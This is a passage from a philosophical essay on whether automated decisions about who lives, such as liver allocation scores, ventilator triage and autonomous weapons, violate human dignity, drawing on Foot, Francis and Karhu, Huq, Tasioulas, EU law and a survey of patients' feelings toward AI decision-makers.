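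Under Foot's distinction, most medical rationing counts as not saving, while using weapons counts as killing. If the liver score ranks a patient second and no other organ arrives, she dies of liver disease. Someone who dies because NICE refused a drug or because another patient got the ventilator also dies of an illness. Speed limits are harder to classify, since the state builds the roads and permits the speeds but drivers cause the crashes. Even if the road system's designers are responsible, as Vision Zero holds, they are more like the builders of an unsafe bridge than like executioners.

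Taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another is hard to classify as either killing or not saving. The hospital has arguably stopped helping the first patient, but a member of staff still has to disconnect someone who may want to live. The case for calling this killing is stronger when the patient is stable and has depended on the ventilator for years. Germany's short-lived ban on withdrawing treatment would make sense to people who think the difference between withdrawing and withholding it matters.

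Foot's distinction between killing and not saving is a serious problem for anyone who uses organ allocation to defend autonomous weapons. People can accept a formula for deciding whom to save without accepting one for deciding whom to kill. Critics of the dignity objection would do better to compare these weapons with artillery or mines.

But the distinction between killing and not saving gives no reason to prefer a soldier to a machine. An army that attacks a trench is killing the people there, whether it uses soldiers or autonomous drones. Foot explains why an army needs a stronger justification than a transplant service, and her explanation applies equally to soldiers and drones.

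### Which moment counts

New York's task force set its cut-offs in 2015, years before anyone could know which patients would need ventilators in a pandemic. Hospital staff would apply them to a particular patient whose name they knew. The excuse that the victims are unknown therefore covers setting the cut-offs but not applying them.

Frick's Decomposition Test, which Francis and Karhu quote, applies to procedures with several stages, each involving the voluntary action of an agent. It requires every action to be "justifiable to each person at that time". Under this test, a later stage is not justified merely because everyone would have welcomed the procedure at the start.

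Steuwer applies the test to a possibly untrue story about an Allied air base in the Second World War. Bomber crews had a 25% chance of surviving. Under another plan, half the crews would have flown one-way missions with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the rest stayed behind. Choosing the crews by a fair lottery would have doubled everyone's chance of survival to 50%, but the base rejected the plan. After the draw, a commander would have had to order particular men to certain death.

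Triage can pass this test. One ventilator cannot keep two people alive, so whoever misses out has no greater complaint than the other patient would have had. Staff can also tell the patient who misses out that somebody else is more likely to survive. That explanation doesn't depend on people not knowing in 2015 who would lose out. The liver score can pass too if its predictions are good. If it wrongly predicts that a young woman can wait, she has a complaint when she misses out on a liver, even if she would have voted for the scheme when she was healthy.

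When two patients need the same ventilator, the shortage already threatens both, so knowing their names doesn't make it wrong to choose between them. A rule that steers a car onto the pavement is worse, because the pedestrian there was safe until the car turned.

Frick applies his test to machines too, treating a program as a stand-in for a human agent. Suppose a hundred children have paraplegia, and a doctor can start an automatic process that picks ten by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the rest. Each child has a 90% chance of being cured, and some families might think the gamble worth taking. Frick thinks starting the process would be wrong, because nobody could justify the experiments to the ten children once the lottery had picked them. He would allow a risky pill that gave every child the same odds.

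Francis and Karhu reply that a machine has nothing to justify, because it is not a moral agent. Only the people who program it and set it going have to justify what they do, and they act before anyone knows who will die. Their own explanation is that the experiment is wrong because it kills children to use their bodies, whenever the lottery takes place. Someone could instead press a button that immediately kills ten children at random, after which doctors use their bodies to find the cure. The children had all agreed to this use of their bodies after death. The later research seems justifiable, so the Decomposition Test doesn't rule it out, but pressing the button is surely just as bad as starting the automatic experiment, which is a good reason to accept Francis and Karhu's explanation.

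### Programs fixed in advance

Francis and Karhu go further, arguing that people may sometimes program a machine to do what a human should not do in the same situation. In their main example, three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, each have a different blood type. Their disease will soon enter one of three equally likely stages, each of which would kill two of them and spare the third. A drug would reverse this, saving the two and killing the one who would have lived.

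Once the doctors know that Ali is safe, giving the drug means killing him to save Bianca and Annabelle, and most people would refuse. But suppose the doctors must decide irreversibly, before they know which patient is safe, whether a medical robot will give the drug later. Programming it to do so cuts each patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third. Francis and Karhu compare this to operating on an unconscious cancer patient when surgery would halve the chance of dying. They think programming the robot is permissible, even though it will later do what a doctor at the bedside should not.

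The obvious objection is that the doctors already know they would reject the drug if they learned which patient was safe, whoever it was. Francis and Karhu reply that delivering aspirin for minor pains is bound to cause a few traffic deaths. Hardly anyone would stop the deliveries, even though many people would save one life rather than cure any number of headaches. This example weakens the objection, but delivering aspirin is a poor model for a robot deliberately giving someone a fatal drug.

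The example also has an awkward consequence for people who want meaningful human control. If a doctor can stop the robot after learning that Ali is safe, it seems the doctor should. Francis and Karhu therefore restrict their argument to machines that nobody can stop, or suggest that a fair decision beforehand may give people a reason not to interfere later. Heyns, by contrast, wants a human to keep a real power to override the machine. That power would let someone decide after the victim's identity is known, so the programmer could no longer rely entirely on having acted in ignorance.

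Hospitals also should not be able to escape responsibility by arranging to be ignorant. If a team could easily wait for a test result but programs the machine early to avoid knowing whom it will kill, its ignorance is a poor excuse. Being in everyone's interest beforehand does not always justify a policy either. Francis and Karhu mention ambulances that could not brake for a pedestrian when more patients would die if they stopped. Such ambulances might improve everyone's chances of survival, but it still seems wrong to build them. Francis and Karhu claim only that acting in everyone's interest beforehand provides some justification.

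That leaves a limited argument for autonomous weapons. Suppose an army is going to attack a village where 1,000 civilians live. Soldiers would probably kill 20 of them and machines only 8. If all the civilians shared the risk equally, using machines would cut each one's risk from 2% to 0.8%. Every civilian would then have reason to prefer the machines, though not necessarily to accept the attack. But suppose the machines often mistake farm tools for rifles, and six of the eight deaths are likely to be among the village's 100 farmers. The farmers' risk would rise to 6%, and the army could not truthfully tell them that the machines were in their interests.

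The defence doesn't cover the enemy fighters, whom the weapon is meant to kill. The programmer may not know who these fighters are, but the fighters have no reason to welcome a more effective weapon. Killing them needs a justification from the ethics of war, as it would if soldiers did it.

Francis and Karhu also consider police robots that would kill everyone at any hostage-taking, including the hostages. If kidnappers knew this, there might be no kidnappings, so programming the robots could be permissible even though ordering such an attack would be wrong. This argument works only if the threat almost never fails to deter. One confused kidnapper would get the hostages killed, and a police force that can't rule this out shouldn't build the robots.

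The automated uses closest to accepted practice are therefore programs that allocate scarce treatment under rules that are fair to the people who may need it, and cars that brake sooner for everyone's benefit. A program that allocates livers doesn't lose this defence just because nobody reviews its ranking. Rationing and speed limits give much less support to programs that kill people who would otherwise be safe, even if somebody set the programs' instructions long in advance.

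None of these differences depends on whether a human or a machine makes the decision. If a doctor and a program follow the same triage rule, they withhold the ventilator from the same patient, whose prospects when the hospital adopted the rule were the same either way. Anyone who objects only to the program needs a reason that concerns who or what makes the decision.

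## How the cases differ: clerk, judge, formula and learned model

Two hypothetical transplant services use the same formula to allocate livers. In the first, a clerk works out each patient's score by hand and must offer the liver to whoever scores highest. In the second, a computer does the same. Both services have the same patient records, so both offer the liver to Anna, who would gain 1,300 days of life from it, while Ben, who would gain 800, keeps waiting.

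The individual-consideration version of the dignity objection counts against both services or neither, because neither the clerk nor the computer checks whether Ben differs from other patients with his test results. The object version doesn't distinguish the services either, since both represent Ben as a number of days. Only the human-decider version could favour the clerk, who knows what it would mean for Ben to die on the waiting list, but that knowledge can't affect the offer. If anybody chose between patients like Anna and Ben, it was the committee that adopted the formula, and its choice applies to both services.

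European Union law also gives little weight to a human who can't change the result. The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Official guidance, which Adams-Prassl (2025) reprints in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, bars organisations from avoiding this rule by having an employee routinely apply a computer's profiles without influencing the result. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who copied the top name from a computer's list would therefore make no legal difference. The rule wouldn't cover a decision by a clerk who did the whole sum on paper, although Ben would be no better off.

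A clerk can still disobey. American juries acquitted murderers to save them from a mandatory death sentence, and a clerk told to skip patients of one religion might refuse or call a newspaper. This protection against bad rules is a good reason to keep people in some institutions, though a clerk can also break a good rule to help a friend. But it doesn't explain why a computer that follows a good rule would wrong Ben if a clerk who follows the same rule would not.

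Someone who accepts the clerk and rejects the computer could say that human awareness matters even when it doesn't change the outcome. A widow may prefer to hear of her husband's death from an officer rather than from an automated message, though the news is the same. But unlike the officer, who is there with the widow, the clerk never meets Ben. Judges and doctors are better examples for the human-decider version of the objection, because they do more than a clerk does.

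### People who answer for the rule

A defender of existing policies may say that people made them and can answer for them. Legislators voted for the speed limits, and transplant specialists chose the goal of the liver score. Huq (2020), a law professor, replies in *A Right to a Human Decision* that people shape learned models too, by deciding what a model should predict, which data to train it on and which facts about a person it will use. He concludes that calls for a human decision are about when people get involved, not whether they do. He also points out that legislatures often pass clauses without agreeing on what they mean, so people may have put less thought into ordinary laws than this defence suggests.

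Choosing a rule still differs from choosing a process that produces one. When NHS Blood and Transplant decided that being in hospital should not affect some patients' scores, it could find the weight for that factor and set it to zero. A large learned model may have no single weight for it. Its developers could remove the fact from the data, but blood test results might still act as a proxy for it. They could answer for the model's goal and its results, but not for each of its criteria. The liver score is already partly the product of such a process, since statisticians derived its weights from data on past patients.

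In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, which discusses replacing judges with machines, the philosopher Tasioulas defends human judges on different grounds. He accepts that designers are responsible for their systems and calls this "a vitally important point". But he thinks a judge who decides one person's case, and stands behind that decision, is answerable to that person more directly than designers are to everyone their system affects. A litigant can value this even after losing.

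This distinguishes a judge from a program, but also from the liver score. Nobody has to answer personally for the decision that Ben must wait. If every life-and-death decision required someone to do so, it would be wrong to use the liver score or any other binding formula that a clerk applies. Tasioulas doesn't go that far. He says that how to weigh answerability against better decisions is a further question. Answerability seems to matter most when the state accuses someone, because the accused has conduct to explain and the judge can respond.

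### The power to depart from the rule

Judges often have residual discretion, and it can do serious harm. Tasioulas describes a study of American asylum cases, assigned at random by the courts, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two co-authors call such unwanted variation "noise", and Sunstein argues that an algorithm would avoid it by giving the same answer to the same case on any day. A refugee who could die if sent home might well prefer an algorithm for that reason.

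Tasioulas objects that a departure from a rule isn't noise if there is a good reason for it, such as avoiding an unforeseen injustice. That is right, but good reasons can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 88%.

Huq argues that human review often makes decisions worse. Sentences varied more from judge to judge after *Booker* made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, and studies of probation officers found that their predictions of reoffending became less accurate when they overrode a statistical tool. Huq also considers a case that seems to favour human review. An automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

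Huq answers that people with bad claims will appeal too. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 applicants for housing, 50 of them wrongly. All 50 appeal, along with 450 who were correctly refused. A reviewer reverses 40 of the wrongful refusals but also 45 of the correct ones. That leaves 10 wrongful refusals and adds 45 wrongful approvals, so the total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 55. With only 18 wrongful approvals, it would have fallen to 28. So review can help or harm, depending on how good the reviewer is. A wrongful refusal may also be worse than a wrongful approval, since a family refused housing could end up on the street.

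Exceptions made by people sometimes turn out well, as they did for most adults who had a liver transplant after a British panel waived the national criteria. But livers are scarce, so each successful transplant may have deprived another patient of one, and survival rates alone can't show that the exceptions saved lives overall.

But discretion has purposes besides accuracy. Suppose a woman who once gave a kidney to a stranger now needs a liver, and a surgeon feels that she deserves to go first. What she deserves won't affect her rank in a program that orders patients by extra days of life, however well it predicts, and it doesn't affect her British score either.

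Developers could give a learned model some of the benefits of discretion, such as responding to facts that no committee had listed and referring borderline cases to a person. But a model built for a fixed goal would still not be free to conclude that the goal is wrong in a particular case. New York's triage officers have very little of that freedom, and British transplant surgeons have none when a ranking determines which patient receives the organ. Judges in capital cases have it because courts required it.

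### Reasons that a person can dispute

Some patients on the British liver list complained that they couldn't understand or question their place in the ranking. The clerk and the computer could both answer Ben by showing him the arithmetic, but a learned model might not be able to.

Tasioulas starts from Plato's *Laws*, which contrasts two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, prescribe by trial and error and explain nothing. Free doctors talk to their patients, explain the illness and treat nobody without consent. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning program trained on vast amounts of data.

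He sets four tests for an explanation of a legal decision:

- It must exist.
- An ordinary person must be able to follow it.
- It must justify the decision, not just describe its cause. One program learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, which explains its answers but doesn't justify them.
- The justification must actually have produced the decision. A program that reached its verdict in one way and then composed a persuasive judgment in another would fail.

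Many human decisions also come without a reliable explanation. Huq notes that the US Supreme Court turns cases away without giving reasons. Tasioulas allows that judges' explanations may often be little better than rationalisations, but he values human judgement partly because it at least makes better explanations possible. That seems a weak reason to prefer human judges, since researchers may also learn to build programs whose explanations are honest.

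The demand for reasons also conflicts with one of the main arguments for having humans decide. Shany and Shereshevsky value a soldier's freedom to spare an enemy on a whim, and Georgia's juries could spare a murderer without saying why. Anyone who wants people to be free to show mercy without explaining it can't also require reasons for every decision about who lives.

Medicine raises a further difficulty, because patients accept many treatments that nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex John London argues that accuracy matters more than explanation in medical AI, and points out that doctors have used aspirin and lithium without knowing how they work. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, reply that the argument fails for scarce resources such as livers. They agree that accuracy helps patients as a group, but think it is procedurally unfair to allocate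 organs with a program that nobody can explain, because patients then can't check it for bias or hold anyone to account.

Their distinction is persuasive. If lithium helps a patient, it hardly matters to them that nobody knows why. But when a program gives a liver to Anna, Ben goes without one even if the program works well, and he has good reason to ask whether it used a factor it shouldn't have. Rueda and colleagues don't rule out unexplainable programs, and they point to recent medical systems that are both accurate and easy to explain.

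None of this is a reason to prefer a decider just because it is human. Ben would have the same complaint if a surgeon picked Anna on a hunch. A published formula is easier to dispute than a hunch or an opaque model.

### Treating someone as an individual

People who dislike statistical decisions often want someone to consider the individual instead. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose 2003 book on profiling Huq cites, argues that this contrast is misleading because all judgement relies on generalisations. A judge who believes a defendant's tears are sincere, for example, is relying on experience of how sincere people behave. Huq adds that programs can use evidence about the particular person and humans can rely on statistics.

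Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to show what remains of the contrast. A laptop displays a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can be 90% confident that the screen is blue now, but would be just as confident if it were not. A friend who walks past and sees blue would normally have noticed if the screen had been another colour. Evidence like the friend's matters for punishment because a penalty deters people only if it depends on what they do.

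A similar distinction applies to weapons. A program might fire at a man because most men in his valley are fighters, or because its camera has detected him shooting. Only the second reason depends on what he is doing. But a human analyst can also rely on the first, and a camera may identify a shooter more reliably than a frightened soldier can.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, thinks individual justice does require a human. He defines it as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. If Schauer is right, judges can't do this either. They can stay alert to how a new case differs from old ones, which is valuable, but it is less obvious that no program could do the same. Binns recognises that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that it could itself be distributed unequally if only some people's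 cases get human attention.

An American appeal court took another view in the case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin into the country on eight occasions. The trial court estimated the total by multiplying the amount he was caught with by eight. The appeal court rejected that estimate, and prosecutors then used average seizures from other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The appeal court rejected this too, because the figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi.

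Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, discusses the case and concludes that courts and police may, in principle, use predictions under certain conditions. A statistical tool may fit its results to a person more closely than broad sentencing categories do, so a lack of personal detail can't be the whole problem. In her view, the wrong is making some people bear extra burdens because others have broken the law. People must therefore be able to know which facts count against them and to avoid those facts by their own choices. Any burdens they can't avoid must be fairly shared or benefit the same people. These conditions rule out the most common uses of such tools for bail and street crime, but perhaps not their use against white-collar crime.

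Jorgensen's conditions are hard to apply to liver allocation, because patients can't choose their blood results and nobody is punishing them. They suit war better. A soldier knows that his uniform makes him a target, but a farmer can't know that his phone calls and night-time journeys resemble an insurgent's. Under Jorgensen's conditions, killing the farmer because of the resemblance would be wrong whether a program or an analyst noticed it.

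### Exceptions to a learned rule

Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from the fact that even a very accurate rule is wrong for somebody. They cite *Woodson* as a case where the courts refused to let a general rule settle a grave matter. They propose that before applying a rule learned from data, a decision-maker should try to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception, and should try harder the more harm the decision could do. The decision-maker should also consider how far the rule takes account of the individual and how uncertain its result is. The person doesn't have to prove that the rule is wrong in their case. Cen and Raghavan link this right to a form of dignity that consists in other people recognizing what is particular about each person.

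Written rules have exceptions too, but Cen and Raghavan give two reasons to worry more about learned ones. It is hard to guess who a learned model will get wrong, because adding a single record to its training data can sometimes change its predictions completely. A widely used model also repeats its mistakes wherever it is used. If every employer uses the same model, an applicant it underrates may never get a job, whereas human recruiters make different mistakes, so one of them might hire her.

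The first worry applies mostly to learned models, but the second applies to any rule that many institutions share. Britain's liver score ranks patients for the whole country, so a young patient whose risk it underestimates can't turn to another hospital that might judge her risk differently.

This right doesn't require a human decision, because a machine could respect it by acting only when its confidence is high enough. That works for weapons and executions, where the cautious choice is to do nothing, but not for a donor liver. If a program gives Ben the liver because he may be an exception, Anna goes without, and she may be an exception too.

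### A right to a human decision

The EU's right to a human decision is limited. Automated decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises them and includes safeguards. The EU's highest court extended the right in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A 2024 directive on platform work is stricter, requiring a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, such as a delivery rider. By contrast, nobody has to approve the British ranking of liver patients before the first offer is made.

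Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, call the general right "unenforceable" and "second-class". But civil society groups objected when a package of reforms threatened to weaken it, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise between member states no longer includes the change.

Huq thinks nobody has justified a general right of this kind. He considers whether it would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and offer reasons, ensure that the state acts on reasons and treats people as individuals, or benefit society. He finds that none of these supports a general right, and that audits of the whole system would often do more good than individual appeals. He would replace it with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In one of his examples, Flint, Michigan, had used an effective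 program to find defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found far fewer.

But Huq's argument doesn't cover every life-and-death decision. He writes mainly about high-volume predictions, and he excludes questions with an ethical element because he thought in 2020 that machines couldn't handle them. Today's models can discuss such questions at length, so inability is no longer an adequate reason to exclude them. He also says keeping people involved in drone strikes might be an obligation if it prevented a rapid increase in killing without seriously harming the war effort. That reason for requiring human control of weapons would depend on consequences, not dignity.

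In reply to arguments like Huq's, Tasioulas says that the process has value as well as the result. For example, he says people have reason to choose their own spouse even if a parent would choose better. In a trial, he values what he calls reciprocity, in which citizens use their reason to follow the law, and judges use theirs to apply it and to answer the arguments put to them. He thinks machines can't take part in this because they can't step back from their goals and commit themselves to a law or a decision. Yet he accepts that better decisions may sometimes outweigh the loss of reciprocity, and he opposes a blanket verdict for or against machines.

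Tasioulas's argument suits courts much better than hospitals or battlefields. A defendant can argue with a judge, but Ben has no hearing at which to argue with the transplant committee, and an enemy soldier can't argue with the gunner shelling his trench. Reciprocity can therefore be a reason to keep human judges without being a reason to replace the liver score with a human or to prefer the gunner to a machine.

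Adams-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the right has failed on every count, including the protection of dignity. He wants people involved at other points. Those affected would help shape the system before it makes decisions and could challenge its results afterwards, and someone would review its overall effects. These measures resemble what British liver patients asked for. But someone killed by a weapon cannot challenge the decision afterwards, so for weapons the protection would have to come earlier.

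### Feeling respected

Machines might also violate dignity by making people feel disrespected. Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Medical AI and human dignity* by keeping the decision the same and changing who made it. They recruited 743 North Americans online and kept the 478 who passed enough attention checks. Participants read two or three short stories with themselves as the patient. The decision-maker was either a healthcare professional or "an AI healthcare app", and the outcome was good or bad. Some stories were about a diagnosis. Others were about whether the patient got a kidney or a ventilator, and these produced 484 of the 1,191 responses. The average ratings for the kidney and ventilator stories were as follows.

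| Rating | Human gives it | AI gives it | Human refuses | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Dehumanisation (1 to 5, higher is worse) | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Appropriate decision-maker (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.61 | 3.66 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 2.70 |

The dehumanisation scale included, for example, a question about whether the decision-maker was treating the participant as an object. Participants felt more dehumanised by an AI than by a human, whether they were given the treatment or refused it. They even felt more dehumanised when an AI gave them the treatment than when a human refused it.

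On the scale for respectful treatment, which asked directly about dignity, however, the difference between human and AI was not statistically significant for kidneys and ventilators, while getting the treatment made a significant difference. For diagnoses, humans scored significantly higher on this scale too. Macquarie University's *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?*, which reports Formosa's account of the research, says there were signs that people worried less about AI in allocating resources.

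A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no difference, and AI had the lower average both times. But these results fit badly with the idea that AI is most insulting when it decides who gets a life-saving treatment. Some participants also made the object version's complaint about human decision-makers. One participant refused by a human wrote of being "treated as a number in an equation".

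The experiment compares something like a judge with an app, not a clerk with a computer. Participants may have imagined that the professional would notice whatever the data left out. They also trusted the app less, so some of their discomfort may have been about accuracy. Formosa and colleagues cite a study by Yokoi and co-authors in which people were reluctant to trust an AI for diagnosis even if it performed as well as a doctor. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites a similar finding by Bigman and Gray (2018) that people often reject algorithms in medicine, criminal justice and war even when the algorithms agree with human decisions. Those results suggest that doubts about accuracy aren't the whole explanation. A closer test of the human-decider version would give all participants the same information about how well a formula works and vary only whether a clerk or a computer applies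 it.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that machine decisions violate dignity. People can feel degraded without being wronged, as many white Americans once did when they had to share a railway carriage with black passengers. People can also be wronged without feeling it, like the victim of Baker's voyeur. And a survey of imaginary patients wouldn't reveal much about how a soldier regards a machine that is attacking him.

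Feelings still matter in other ways. Distress is a harm, and patients who feel like objects may avoid treatment or refuse to donate their organs. Feelings can also help determine what an act expresses. Spitting at someone's feet is an insult partly because people take it as one, and if nearly everyone took a machine's decision as contempt, a government that knew this would have a reason not to let machines decide. That would be a real argument from dignity, but it would last only as long as the custom did. Such customs can change, as with the once common view that it was rude to make a caller talk to an answering machine.
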